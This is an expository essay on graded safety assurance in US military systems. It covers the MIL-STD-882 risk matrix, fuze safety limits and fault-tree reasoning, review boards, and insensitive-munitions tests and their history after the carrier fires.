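# Graded assurance: conventional munitions, nuclear surety and frontier AI

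## How a weapon safety standard sets its bar

The United States military wants weapons to work on command and stay harmless the rest of the time, but how much proof of safety it demands depends on the weapon. A fuze keeps a munition safe until launch and then sets it off, and its safety system may have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing before the munition arms. For a nuclear weapon in the conditions its designers expect, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. There is no numerical limit for an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it.

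Requirements of this kind concern assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a stated harm. An engineer who is right that a fuze is safe but cannot show why has no assurance to offer. Graded assurance means requiring more evidence and setting stricter limits where more harm is possible. Each level of such a scheme, called a tier, has its own limit, required evidence, approver and rules for exceptions. A nuclear explosion is far worse than a shell that bursts too early, which can explain why the numbers above are stricter for nuclear weapons, but not why they differ by a factor of exactly one thousand. Autonomous weapons have no number, even though they can also cause harm.

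### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a weapon works as designed when fired. Safety, according to the nuclear handbook, concerns how things fail. A fuze that never goes off is safe but useless, and a fuze that performs well at the target can still kill people in the depot if it goes off whenever anyone touches it. Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, a thousand successful firings show that a fuze works when it should, but not whether it would go off in a burning truck.

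The two properties also compete. Each lock that prevents a weapon from detonating must open when the weapon is meant to detonate. If two locks each open properly 99 times in 100, both open about 98 times in 100. The Department of Defense accepts that designers trade safety features against performance. Not every US warhead has every available safety feature, but all must meet the same safety criteria.

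"Safety" here means keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or hazardous way. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute call this the traditional systems-engineering sense and distinguish it from the many meanings the word has acquired in AI research.

### The Pentagon's general standard

MIL-STD-882 is the general method for judging hazards in weapons and most other military equipment. The current revision is E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended by Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard's stated concerns. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists only minor edits besides that, none of them to the risk matrix or the software tables. A revision F may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024),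 in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft a new revision if the group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still lists the amended revision E as the most current, and a supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May also cites revision E.

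The standard covers mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. For each hazard, engineers judge how severe the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is. Severity has four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could cause a lost work day or cost at least $100,000, and Negligible if the harm would be smaller than that.

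Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable. An appendix suggests a figure for each level, though it has the status of guidance and programs can define their own numbers. The matrix combines the two judgments into a risk level:

| Probability, with suggested figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
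| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

One further level, Eliminated, applies only where the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into it.

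These figures mean little without a denominator, and the appendix leaves open whether that is the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours or years of service. The choice matters because a one-in-a-million chance per flight hour comes to about one in 125 over the life of an aircraft that flies 8,000 hours.

The matrix also stops distinguishing between hazards at the levels of severity and probability where the special weapon regimes begin. Its top severity category starts at a single death, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic falls in the same category as one that could destroy a city. Its lowest probability level covers everything below one in a million, so a fuze that narrowly beats its limit and a weapon a thousand times safer are both rated Medium. Risk analysts distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event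 that kills many people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West find that distinction in the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. MIL-STD-882 has no separate category for events that kill thousands. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating high-risk AI, the International Electrotechnical Commission's civilian scheme goes slightly further by reserving "catastrophic" for multiple deaths, placing a single death one category lower, and including an "incredible" class for chances below one in ten million. But it still puts ten deaths and a million deaths in the same category.

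Before anyone accepts a risk, the program has to look for ways to lower it, in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, engineered devices that interrupt it, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on these last measures alone.

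An official must sign off on any risk that remains. The standard leaves the choice of official to separate acquisition instructions. Under revision D, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2005), the program manager accepted Medium risks, a program executive officer accepted Serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service or agency, accepted High risks. In the Navy, that executive was an assistant secretary, according to a Navy instruction (U.S. Navy, 2007). For Serious and High risks, revision E also requires formal concurrence from a representative of the system's future users who holds the same rank as the accepting official.

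The matrix does not forbid a High risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without more mitigation, so Khlaaf and Myers West are only loosely right to describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk. The standard sets how senior the signatory must be and leaves the decision to that person, whereas the limits for fuzes and nuclear weapons are requirements on the design itself.

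### When nobody can put a number on it

The scheme does not work for software because engineers cannot reliably estimate one of its two inputs, probability. The Department of Defense acknowledges that estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and that historical data cannot supply the figure. Engineers therefore replace probability with a measure of how much control the software has.

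The standard defines five software control categories. In the highest, "autonomous", the software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and no person or other mechanism has a chance to detect a fault and intervene. This category is broader than autonomous weapons and could include a valve controller. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows an operator information that calls for immediate action. In the third category, the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant protection as a backup. Software in the fourth category only informs an operator's decisions, and software in the fifth has no bearing on safety.

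The standard combines the control category with the severity of the possible mishap to give a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the "level of rigor", the amount of checking the program must do. For software that could contribute to a death, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety-specific tests, if the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The program can skip the code analysis if the software has redundant protection behind it, and both the code and design analyses if the software only informs an operator. Where the worst outcome is Negligible, safety-specific testing is enough even for autonomous software.

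This is a sensible way to direct effort, but it measures work done and produces no failure rate to compare with one in a million. A program can complete every task on the list and still ship a serious fault. It can also leave tasks unfinished. At index 1 that counts as a High risk, and the program manager then either funds the tasks or prepares a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk.

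Another part of the guidance rates risk by how many safeguards would remain after a software defect. If no independent working interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action until some condition holds) would remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap, the risk is High. With one interlock or human action remaining it is Serious, with two Medium, and with three Low. A stricter convention applies in fault trees, the diagrams that work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Smith quotes the joint services' software safety handbook as requiring analysts to give software errors a probability of one, meaning certain failure, where they have no supporting analysis. Software without that analysis therefore contributes nothing to the safety claim, which has to rest on the surrounding hardware.

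### What testing can prove

Testing alone can't show that a hardware failure rate is very small, because the number of tests needed grows as the rate shrinks and soon becomes impractical.

Suppose that a safety device fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

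*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in a hundred. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and one in a billion takes about three billion, which would last 95 years at one test per second. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the one-in-a-million claim would then need about 4.7 million trials. These bounds apply only to the conditions that the testers reproduced, so three million clean trials on a bench give no bound on the failure rate in a fire.

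Designers can avoid testing for a very low failure rate directly by testing each safeguard separately. Suppose a weapon has two safeguards, and each fails once in a thousand trials. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million, and engineers can check each safeguard with about 3,000 trials without a failure instead of testing the pair three million times. Most claims of very high safety are made this way. Engineers test the parts to establish modest figures, then use an argument about the design to justify multiplying them.

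Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is accurate only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards, or many copies of a system, at once. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 trials, and one in a hundred of each safeguard's failures comes from something the two share, such as a bad batch of the same component. The shared cause then defeats both once in 100,000 trials, and with independent failures included, the pair fails about eleven times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Testing would probably not reveal this, because 3,000 trials would miss a one-in-100,000 event about 97% of the time.

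The usual defence against shared flaws is to use several safeguards that differ from one another. US nuclear weapons typically carry two stronglinks, locks that open only to a particular pattern of signals. The Department of Defense explains that each has its own pattern so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. Software is especially vulnerable because every copy of a program contains the same faults. Running a million copies on the same input gives roughly as much evidence as running one, and an input that triggers a fault may make them all fail together.

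### Five questions for any regime

A single number, or the lack of one, reveals little about how demanding a regime is. Five questions bring out the rest.

1. Which event must not happen? A narrow event, such as a fuze arming too early, is easier to define, test and argue about than a broad one, such as an attack on the wrong target.

2. What limit applies? It may be a probability, a required result in a test, or a judgment that an official has to make. Where it is a probability, the denominator belongs to the limit.

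3. What evidence counts, and who has to produce it? In mature high-risk industries, *Affirmative safety* notes, the burden of proof lies on the developer. The guidance in MIL-STD-882 leans the same way, in that programs should treat insufficient evidence about software as a risk in its own right.

4. Who approves? An official who answers for a program's cost and schedule has reasons to accept a risk that an outside reviewer lacks. Under the 2005 ladder, program managers accepted Medium risks, the level that the matrix gives to a Catastrophic hazard with an Improbable chance.

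5. How are exceptions made? A waiver is formal permission to field something that does not meet a requirement, and a strict limit with frequent waivers can bind less than a looser limit without them. MIL-STD-882 lets the military services approve their own versions of its matrix. It has less need of waivers than a fixed limit would, because accepting a High risk is already part of the ordinary procedure.

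## Fuzes: one failure in a million before arming

A shell can spend decades in storage and transport, then a minute or so in flight, and its fuze has to work in both periods. *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook (1994)* lists three functions of a fuze. Safety means keeping the munition harmless through storage, transport, rough handling and launch. Arming means detecting a real launch and then connecting the parts that can set the munition off. Firing means sensing the right place or moment and starting the explosion.

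An unarmed fuze keeps a hard knock or a stray current from reaching the main charge, so designers most fear a fuze that arms too early, when the same knock can kill the people loading the weapon. According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, an Army briefing (Redington, 2024), fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent signs of launch before a fuze could arm. Redington writes that most of the requirements since then were "paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians".

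MIL-STD-1316 sets the American safety rules for fuze design. The Navy issued it in June 1967, the Army issued a separate standard in 1969, and the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970) replaced both. The rules described below are those of revision E (1998), as changed by revision F, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), which is the current text. A one-page notice with the same title validated revision F in 2023. Work on revision G has started, according to Ostar-Exel and Picinic's August 2026 briefing, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*.

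### Two locks that open for different reasons

A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent arming by itself. A different physical condition, which the standard calls an environment, must release each one. In a typical artillery shell, the force of acceleration at firing, called setback, releases one feature, and the spin from the rifled barrel releases the other. A fall from a truck may jolt a crated fuze hard, but does not also spin it like a shell in flight.

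Designers should avoid safety features that respond to any environment the fuze could meet before launch. At least one safety feature must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move. Pressing a launch button can count as one of the two environments only if it irreversibly commits the munition to launch. The design must not let anyone arm an assembled fuze by hand, and it must delay arming until the munition has had time to get clear of the launcher.

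The Army's reviewers interpret "independent" strictly. In Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, the board's chairman explains that defeating one safety feature must not affect the other, and that the two must sense different things. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different, so two separate setback locks would normally not qualify as independent. The board also prefers features that sense the launch environment to those that respond to events inside the munition, such as a cable disconnecting or a guidance computer signalling normal operation, because a fault can cause such an event without a launch.

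Designers must ensure that no single fault can arm the fuze before or at the start of the arming sequence. They cannot guarantee this during the sequence, because the locks have to open at some point. They must keep any single-point failures to a minimum and confine them to the last moments of the arming delay.

### Stopping the explosion or stopping the current

The explosives in a munition form a chain called the explosive train. A small amount of sensitive explosive starts it, and less sensitive material carries the detonation to the main charge. In an interrupted train, a barrier or a misaligned block separates the sensitive explosive from the rest until arming, so that if the detonator fires by accident, the detonation does not reach the main charge.

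"Armed" needs a definition because a barrier can be partly out of the way. Revision F, as quoted in Lalbahadur's *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (2018), defines an interrupted fuze as armed once the barrier's position would let the detonation through at a rate of 0.5 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 600 firings without a breakthrough to show directly that one position is still safe.

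A non-interrupted train has no barrier, so safety depends on keeping electrical energy away from the initiator, the component that starts the detonation. Designers may use only approved, less sensitive explosives in the train, and the initiator must not fire at less than 500 volts. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a planned rule that most such fuzes have at least three switches, controlled by at least two safety features and at least two separate logic devices. At least one switch must be dynamic, meaning it has to keep opening and closing to build up the firing voltage, so it delivers none if it jams in either position. The Army board also bars any clock signal in the fuze that could drive this switch by accident.

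Janow traced the 500-volt figure through successive revisions and concluded that the drafters probably wanted to exclude an older, more sensitive type of initiator, and that 500 was the lowest voltage everyone present could agree to. He still opposed changing it, because he saw no compelling argument for another number and thought that a threshold loses its purpose if it keeps changing.

### Rules for embedded software

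Any logic that performs a safety function must be in hardware or firmware, and no conditions the fuze would survive may be able to erase or alter it. Development programs must determine how much software contributes to releasing each safety feature. Where software directly controls or removes a feature, they must analyse and test that software in detail for design weaknesses and for hardware faults that could spread through it.

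Revision F put logic devices in a section of their own. As Janow described the draft in 2012, the safety features have to be functionally isolated from everything else the munition computes. Any component that designers cannot isolate, including software, counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the whole standard. This makes it burdensome to use a missile's guidance computer to determine whether a launch has happened. In Lalbahadur's quiz, one design fails because the fuze does not sense the launch itself. It only receives a message from the guidance processor that the processor's accelerometer has measured ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. The board would accept a design in which the fuze received the raw accelerometer readings and interpreted them with its own logic.

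Reviewers also want as little safety-critical software as possible. If a fuze has several logic devices, they prefer that only one be safety-critical. Simpler hardware does not guarantee safety. In *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011), a Navy engineer cautions that designers can implement any kind of logic device unsafely, including those that look better suited to the job.

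### The limits, phase by phase

*MIL-STD-1316E* sets these limits on the safety system failure rate, which is the share of fuzes in which the safety system fails to prevent arming or functioning in a given phase:

| Phase | Failures to prevent arming | Failures to prevent functioning |
|---|---|---|
| From manufacture until someone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
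| Until the munition leaves the tube, if it is tube-launched | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then (or from the start of arming, if there is no tube) to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Redington gives the same figures for launched munitions and cites revision F. The foreword to revision F mentions additional evaluation of the failure rate, so the revision appears to change how programs demonstrate the figures.

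Each limit is a probability per fuze over a whole phase. A fuze that waits thirty years in a depot has the same limit as one that a crew fires within a month. If a million fuzes just met the limits, one might arm or go off before anyone meant to fire it, 100 might arm inside the barrel, and 1,000 might arm between the muzzle and safe separation.

The permitted failure rate rises partly because fewer friendly people are at risk as the munition moves away. Before launch, the munition is close to its handlers and often to other munitions. A burst in the barrel could still kill the crew, so the limit on functioning stays at one in a million. The limit on arming there is looser because an armed fuze still needs something to trigger it. The two limits are consistent if at most one in 100 of the fuzes that arm in the barrel explode there. Beyond the muzzle, the danger to the crew falls with distance,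 and this phase of flight is short.

Safe separation is the distance at which a munition's explosion poses only a small risk to those who launched it. The Army board sets it at the distance where a burst would give the crew a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking bare skin. This figure assumes the munition has burst and depends on how it fragments, so a better fuze does not change it. Crews sometimes need a fuze to arm closer, for example to hit a nearby target. In the Navy, the program must then quantify the added danger to the user.

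### A fault tree with two locks

Suppose that the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree is "the fuze arms in storage", and that the fuze has two safety features, A and B, each of which fails in one fuze out of 1,000. Both have to fail for the fuze to arm, so an AND gate joins them. If the failures are independent, the probability is one in a million, which is exactly the limit. Now suppose that a badly adjusted machine assembles both features wrongly in one fuze out of 50,000. This fault is enough by itself to cause the top event, so it joins the tree through an OR gate. The formula for an OR gate is P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X)P(Y), and the last term is negligible for numbers this small. The result is 1 + 20 = 21 premature armings per million fuzes, which is 21 times the limit.

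Improving the locks does almost nothing about this:

| Design | Independent failures per million | Shared fault per million | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two locks, no shared fault | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two locks, shared fault | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Same, with one lock made ten times better | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Same as the second row, plus a third lock with the same fault | 0.001 | 20 | 20 |

The designer has to remove the shared fault or make it much rarer. Even then, the locks need some margin. Two locks that each fail independently once in 2,000 use up a quarter of the one-in-a-million allowance, leaving 0.75 per million for faults they share.

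People can be the shared cause. Soto, a Navy fuze engineer, gives the example of a rocket that fired accidentally on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* in July 1967. Two teams had each bypassed one safety because they thought the other would still work. The fire and explosions that followed killed 134 people. The bypassed safeguards were meant to prevent launch, which a separate standard, MIL-STD-1901, covers. It sets the same limit of one failure in a million before arming begins for the ignition systems of rocket and missile motors. The case is a worse failure of independence than a bad batch of parts, because each team relied on the other safeguard when it bypassed its own.

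The tree also shows the effect of assuming that software is almost certain to fail, a convention the Army board shares, as Redington explains. If a program lets software alone release lock B, the two-lock tree becomes 1/1,000 × 1, a thousand times over the limit. If software only gives the firing command, and both hardware locks still separate that command from the main charge, the result stays at one in a million and the analyst can ignore the software's internal workings. For probabilities this high, analysts must also use the exact OR formula, because adding two faults with a 50 percent chance each gives 100 percent, when the true chance of at least one fault is 75 percent.

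The two-lock design partly explains the later limits. Once launch has properly released lock A, only lock B prevents arming, and B fails once in 1,000, which is also the limit between tube exit and safe separation. The drafters may or may not have reasoned this way, but a much stricter limit for that phase would require a third lock or far more reliable ones.

### Where the numbers come from

Testing alone cannot confirm a one-in-a-million rate, so programs have to calculate it and verify it "to the extent practical by test and analysis". They use a fault tree together with failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which traces the consequences of each way a component could fail. They also use both methods to look for single faults that could defeat the whole system.

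For launched munitions, Redington regards that search as the main purpose of a fault tree. The component probabilities come from conservative engineering judgment, historical documents and handbooks of electronic failure rates. Reviewers should judge how robust the design is and give little weight to a manufacturer's good inspection record. Redington adds that relying on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the purpose of the calculation. The one-in-a-million limit therefore mostly tests the design's structure. It rules out designs that have only one lock or depend on software, but the calculated figure poorly predicts how many fuzes will arm early.

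Designers at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division in China Lake, California, gave a similar reason for their conservative approach. They said that a failure has extremely severe consequences, and that it is hard to establish the true failure rate with adequate confidence across every situation from factory to target, including accidents and combat. A fault tree contains only the faults that somebody thought of. Redington advises engineers to assume that anything that can go wrong will, and says that most new kinds of failure involve human factors. He noted in 2024 that no single standard documented well how to build fault trees, and a joint procedure was still in preparation in August 2026.

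### Testing with one lock removed

The tests come from *MIL-STD-331 Rev. D* (2017), the fourth and current revision of a standard first issued in 1951. Testers jolt fuzes, tumble them, shake them as a truck would, store them at temperatures from −54 to 71 °C and expose them to salt fog, rain and dust. The required result depends on the test. A fuze must be safe to use after a 1.5-metre drop but need only be safe to dispose of after a 12-metre drop. Other tests check that the barrier holds when the detonator fires and find the shortest distance at which the fuze arms. NATO also requires fuzes to go through tests in sequence, because a fuze that survives cold and vibration separately might not survive one after the other.

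A fuze with two locks could pass all of these tests with one lock broken, because the other would hide the fault. According to Janow's account of the draft, Revision F therefore requires tests of "subverted" safety, in which engineers defeat one feature and check whether the rest still hold. These tests also let engineers check each lock's figure in the fault tree separately, and even a few trials can reveal that one lock depends on the other.

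Some fuzes for airburst rounds had no spin lock, and the Army board relied partly on such a test to accept the design. Soldiers fire these rounds at enemies behind cover, often over friendly troops, and a fire-control system tells the fuze where to burst. At the burst point, a piston driven by stored energy broke a small tab and pushed the barrier aside. According to Janow, this conflicted with the safety standards in two ways, since the tab was only an obstruction and not a true lock, and the energy for arming came from inside the fuze instead of from flight. Engineers jolted and tumbled fuzes with the setback lock missing, and the tab held. The board also relied on the record of similar pistons, which had not fired without the right signals, and on the finding that at least two safety features would have to fail in any credible accident. Janow still asked fuze makers to find a better way.

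### The review boards

*MIL-STD-1316E* requires certification by a service's safety reviewers for every new or altered fuze design and every new use of an existing design. The Army has its Fuze Safety Review Board, the Navy and Marine Corps share a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board with a specialist fuze panel, and the Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. The boards meet jointly to review fuzes that several services use.

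An Army program needs an interim certificate before initial production and a final one before fielding. Each certificate covers one configuration in one application. Janow complains that some contractors and department staff have implied to customers that an approved fuze would pass automatically in another weapon.

The Navy panel asks for a data package three weeks before a review. The package includes the fault tree with its assumptions, an independent assessment of that tree, test results, and a table comparing the design with each requirement. A typical review lasts four to six hours. Members then confer for two hours or more, and their findings need the parent board's approval. Soto lists 14 members of the panel in 2011, six of them from China Lake, where the Navy also designs fuzes. The members are independent of the program under review, but they come from the small professional community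 that designs fuzes. Reviewers also face time pressure, since a 2025 directive gives weapons boards 30 days to answer requests to arm small drones.

A program can still proceed with a fuze that fails a requirement. In the Navy, the program identifies the hazard that the shortfall creates, quantifies it and tries to reduce it, and then an official at the appropriate level accepts the remaining risk under MIL-STD-882. Signed acceptance of risk, as in the general standard, can thus replace the one-in-a-million limit. Janow calls the interim and final Army certificates mandatory, but his process chart includes a branch in which the official in charge of the program's major decisions proceeds without one. He describes the board as a gatekeeper and places final responsibility for safety on that official, the program manager and the project team. Neither he nor Soto says how often programs use these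 routes, so it is hard to judge how much they weaken the limit.

### Whom the standard leaves out

The limits apply until safe separation, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. They do not cover civilians near the target or limit duds, the munitions that land without exploding and may kill someone years later. In the Army, a separate system safety board handles unexploded ordnance, reliability and danger to troops under the flight path. Cluster munitions have their own policy on duds.

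Safety features can add to the number of duds, because a lock that fails to open at the target leaves live explosive on the ground. A fuze whose locks often fail this way can still meet every limit in the table.

*MIL-STD-1316E* requires fuzes to have features that help bomb disposal teams make them safe. Electrically fired fuzes must also lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of the end of their arming life or of a failure. The draft of Revision F, as Janow described it, replaced the 30 minutes with "as short as practical". These rules do not limit the number of duds, and the energy requirement does not apply to mechanical fuzes, which have no electrical charge to lose.

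### The five questions

1. **Which event must not happen?** The fuze must not arm or function before the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it.

2. **What limit applies?** The limit on arming is one failure in a million fuzes before the arming sequence begins, one in 10,000 inside a launch tube and one in 1,000 from then to safe separation. Functioning has a limit of one in a million until the munition leaves the tube.

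3. **What evidence counts, and who has to produce it?** The program must supply a fault tree built on conservative assumptions, an analysis of how each component could fail, and physical tests, some with a safety feature defeated. The tests support the calculated rate but cannot confirm it.

4. **Who approves?** A board of government specialists outside the program certifies the design for one weapon at a time.

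5. **How are exceptions made?** In the Navy, a program can quantify the risk of a shortfall and ask a suitably senior official to accept it. In the Army, the official in charge of the program can proceed without the board's certificate.

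## Insensitive munitions: safe "to the extent practicable"

A fuze keeps a munition from setting itself off, but enough heat or a hard enough blow can still set off the main charge directly. Insensitive munitions are designed to react mildly to fire, bullets, fragments or a neighbouring explosion. The American requirement for them grew out of fires on aircraft carriers, where sailors work among fuelled aircraft armed with bombs and missiles.

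### The carrier fires

Hayles (2005), in *How Safe Should Our Weapons Be?*, a research report for the Air War College, gives the losses from four of these fires, with costs in dollars of the time:

| Ship | Date | Killed | Injured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Oriskany* | October 1966 | 44 | 156 | $11.0 million |
| USS *Forrestal* | July 1967 | 134 | 161 | $182.1 million |
| USS *Enterprise* | January 1969 | 28 | 343 | $126.2 million |
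| USS *Nimitz* | May 1981 | 14 | 48 | $78.4 million |

Together the four fires destroyed 72 aircraft and damaged 42 more. Fire on a crowded flight deck heats the weapons there, and a bomb that detonates kills people fighting the fire and spreads it to more aircraft. The Navy later estimated that insensitive munitions would have saved 148 lives and 60 of the 72 aircraft, though about 70 sailors would still have died. The Navy had already adopted its insensitive munitions policy when it made this estimate, which cannot be tested.

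Armies have the same problem on land. In July 1991 a heater fire in an artillery resupply vehicle at Camp Doha, Kuwait, spread to the ammunition around it. Three people died, and the fire and explosions destroyed more than 150 vehicles. According to an account that Hayles quotes, the Army lost more tanks there than in the war against Iraq that year.

### How designers make a munition react mildly

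Designers can start by using a less sensitive explosive. IMX-101, which the Army chose to replace TNT in artillery shells, combines two explosives that are hard to set off with a third ingredient that melts easily, so factories can pour the mixture into shells much as they pour TNT. Some nuclear warheads use an insensitive high explosive for similar reasons. Insensitive explosives are also harder to detonate on purpose, so the shell needs a strong booster charge between the fuze and the main charge.

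They can also let the pressure out. When explosive burns inside a sealed steel case, the gas it produces raises the pressure, which makes it burn faster until the case bursts. A part that melts in a fire opens a vent before this happens. The U.S. Army's *Common Low-cost IM Explosive Program* (2011) describes heating trials in which a shell with the standard nose plug exploded, and partial venting made the reaction milder.

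The remaining tool is packaging. Barriers between shells on a pallet can stop one detonation from causing the next, and a strong container can shield a missile. Test results then depend on the packaging. By 2005 the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile was the only major Air Force or Navy weapon to have passed all its insensitive munitions tests, but it passed them inside its storage container, so the result does not cover the same missile hanging from a wing.

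### Six tests and a scale of violence

The tests are in MIL-STD-2105, the Pentagon's standard for assessing the hazards of non-nuclear munitions. The Navy added insensitive munitions tests and pass marks to it in 1991, and a version for all the services followed in 1994. GlobalSpec's *Hazard Assessment Tests for Non-Nuclear Munitions* (2022) lists revision E, of 6 January 2022, as the latest. The procedures now come largely from NATO, whose members share a common policy under a standardization agreement, STANAG 4439. Its current text is NATO's *Policy for Introduction and Assessment of Insensitive Munitions (IM)* (2018), and a 2022 NATO publication of the same name contains the assessment method.

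The table combines the threats and pass marks in Beyard (2007), in *U.S. Insensitive Munitions Policy Update*, with the NATO procedures that Tomasello, Jacq and colleagues, in *Insensitive Munitions Test STANAG Updates (Part 2)*, describe:

| Test | What testers do | What it represents | Worst reaction that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | Surround the munition with flames averaging over 800 °C | A fuel fire in a truck or on a flight deck | Burning |
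| Slow heating | Warm it steadily in an oven until it reacts | A fire in the next magazine | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Fire three .50-calibre armour-piercing bullets at it, at about 850 metres per second | Small arms fire | Burning |
| Fragment impact | Fire an 18.6-gram fragment at it, at about 2,530 metres per second | Splinters from a bomb or shell | Burning |
| Sympathetic reaction | Set off one munition beside others of the same type | A detonation in the same stack | Explosion |
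| Shaped charge jet | Hit it with the thin, very fast jet of metal from an 81 mm shaped charge | A rocket-propelled grenade | Explosion |

"Burning" and "explosion" are two of the six levels on a scale of reactions. In Type I, the worst, the whole charge detonates, and in Type II only part of it does. In Type III, called an explosion, pressure ruptures the case violently, but the charge does not detonate. In Type IV, deflagration, the charge burns fast and forcefully enough that it can throw pieces or propel the munition. In Type V it simply burns, and in Type VI there is no sustained reaction.

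The line between Types IV and V must be precise because four of the tests depend on it. Under *MIL-STD-2105D*, the revision before the current one, a reaction is Type IV if at least one piece travels more than 15 metres with more than 20 joules of energy. Twenty joules is about the energy of a two-kilogram weight after a one-metre fall. Scorers also look for dents in the steel plates around the munition, measure blast pressure and collect unburned explosive.

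A program can drop a test or change its settings based on a threat hazard assessment, which covers what could happen to the munition from factory to disposal. The service's reviewers have to approve the assessment.

According to Beyard, the Pentagon based the pass marks on what firefighters need and what the platform needs to survive, but it also wanted requirements that would push technology without being unattainable. He calls the shaped charge test a "pragmatic threat considering technology potential", and notes that more severe jets and bullets exist. The sympathetic reaction test does not cover mixed storage or several munitions detonating at once. A munition that passes may therefore still detonate in a real attack or depot fire.

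Some test settings are conventions, and specialists have revised them. The older slow heating test raised the temperature by 3.3 °C an hour, so it took more than two days to heat a munition from 20 to 200 °C. The main NATO procedure since 2020 holds the munition at 50 °C, then raises the temperature by 15 °C an hour, reaching 200 °C ten hours later. Testers still use the old rate for the United Nations hazard classification, which determines how close together depots may store munitions.

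### The Navy's deadline and the resistance to it

In May 1984 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Watkins, ordered that all Navy munitions be designed to minimize the effects of accidents and attacks, using the least sensitive material that still met operational needs. An April 1986 master plan set the goal of converting the whole arsenal by 1995.

The fullest account of what followed is a history by Ray Beauregard, who worked in the Navy's insensitive munitions office and openly takes a side in the dispute. Its chapter *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy* reproduces an October 1985 paper by a team drawn largely from the offices that bought the Navy's air-launched weapons. The team argued that the new explosives were more expensive and only slightly less sensitive, and that the gain in safety under realistic conditions would be too small to justify more delay in building up stocks.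 It thought a ship or a battalion of Marines was much more likely to be lost for lack of the right weapons than in an accident that a safer explosive would have prevented.

Beauregard replies that the cost of the new technology was negligible compared with the ships, aircraft and lives already lost in the carrier fires. He criticizes the team for ignoring PBXN-109, a new bomb explosive that met every requirement except the one for sympathetic detonation. The Navy approved it for a general-purpose bomb only in October 1986, a year after the team wrote, but he maintains that industry could already produce much less sensitive munitions.

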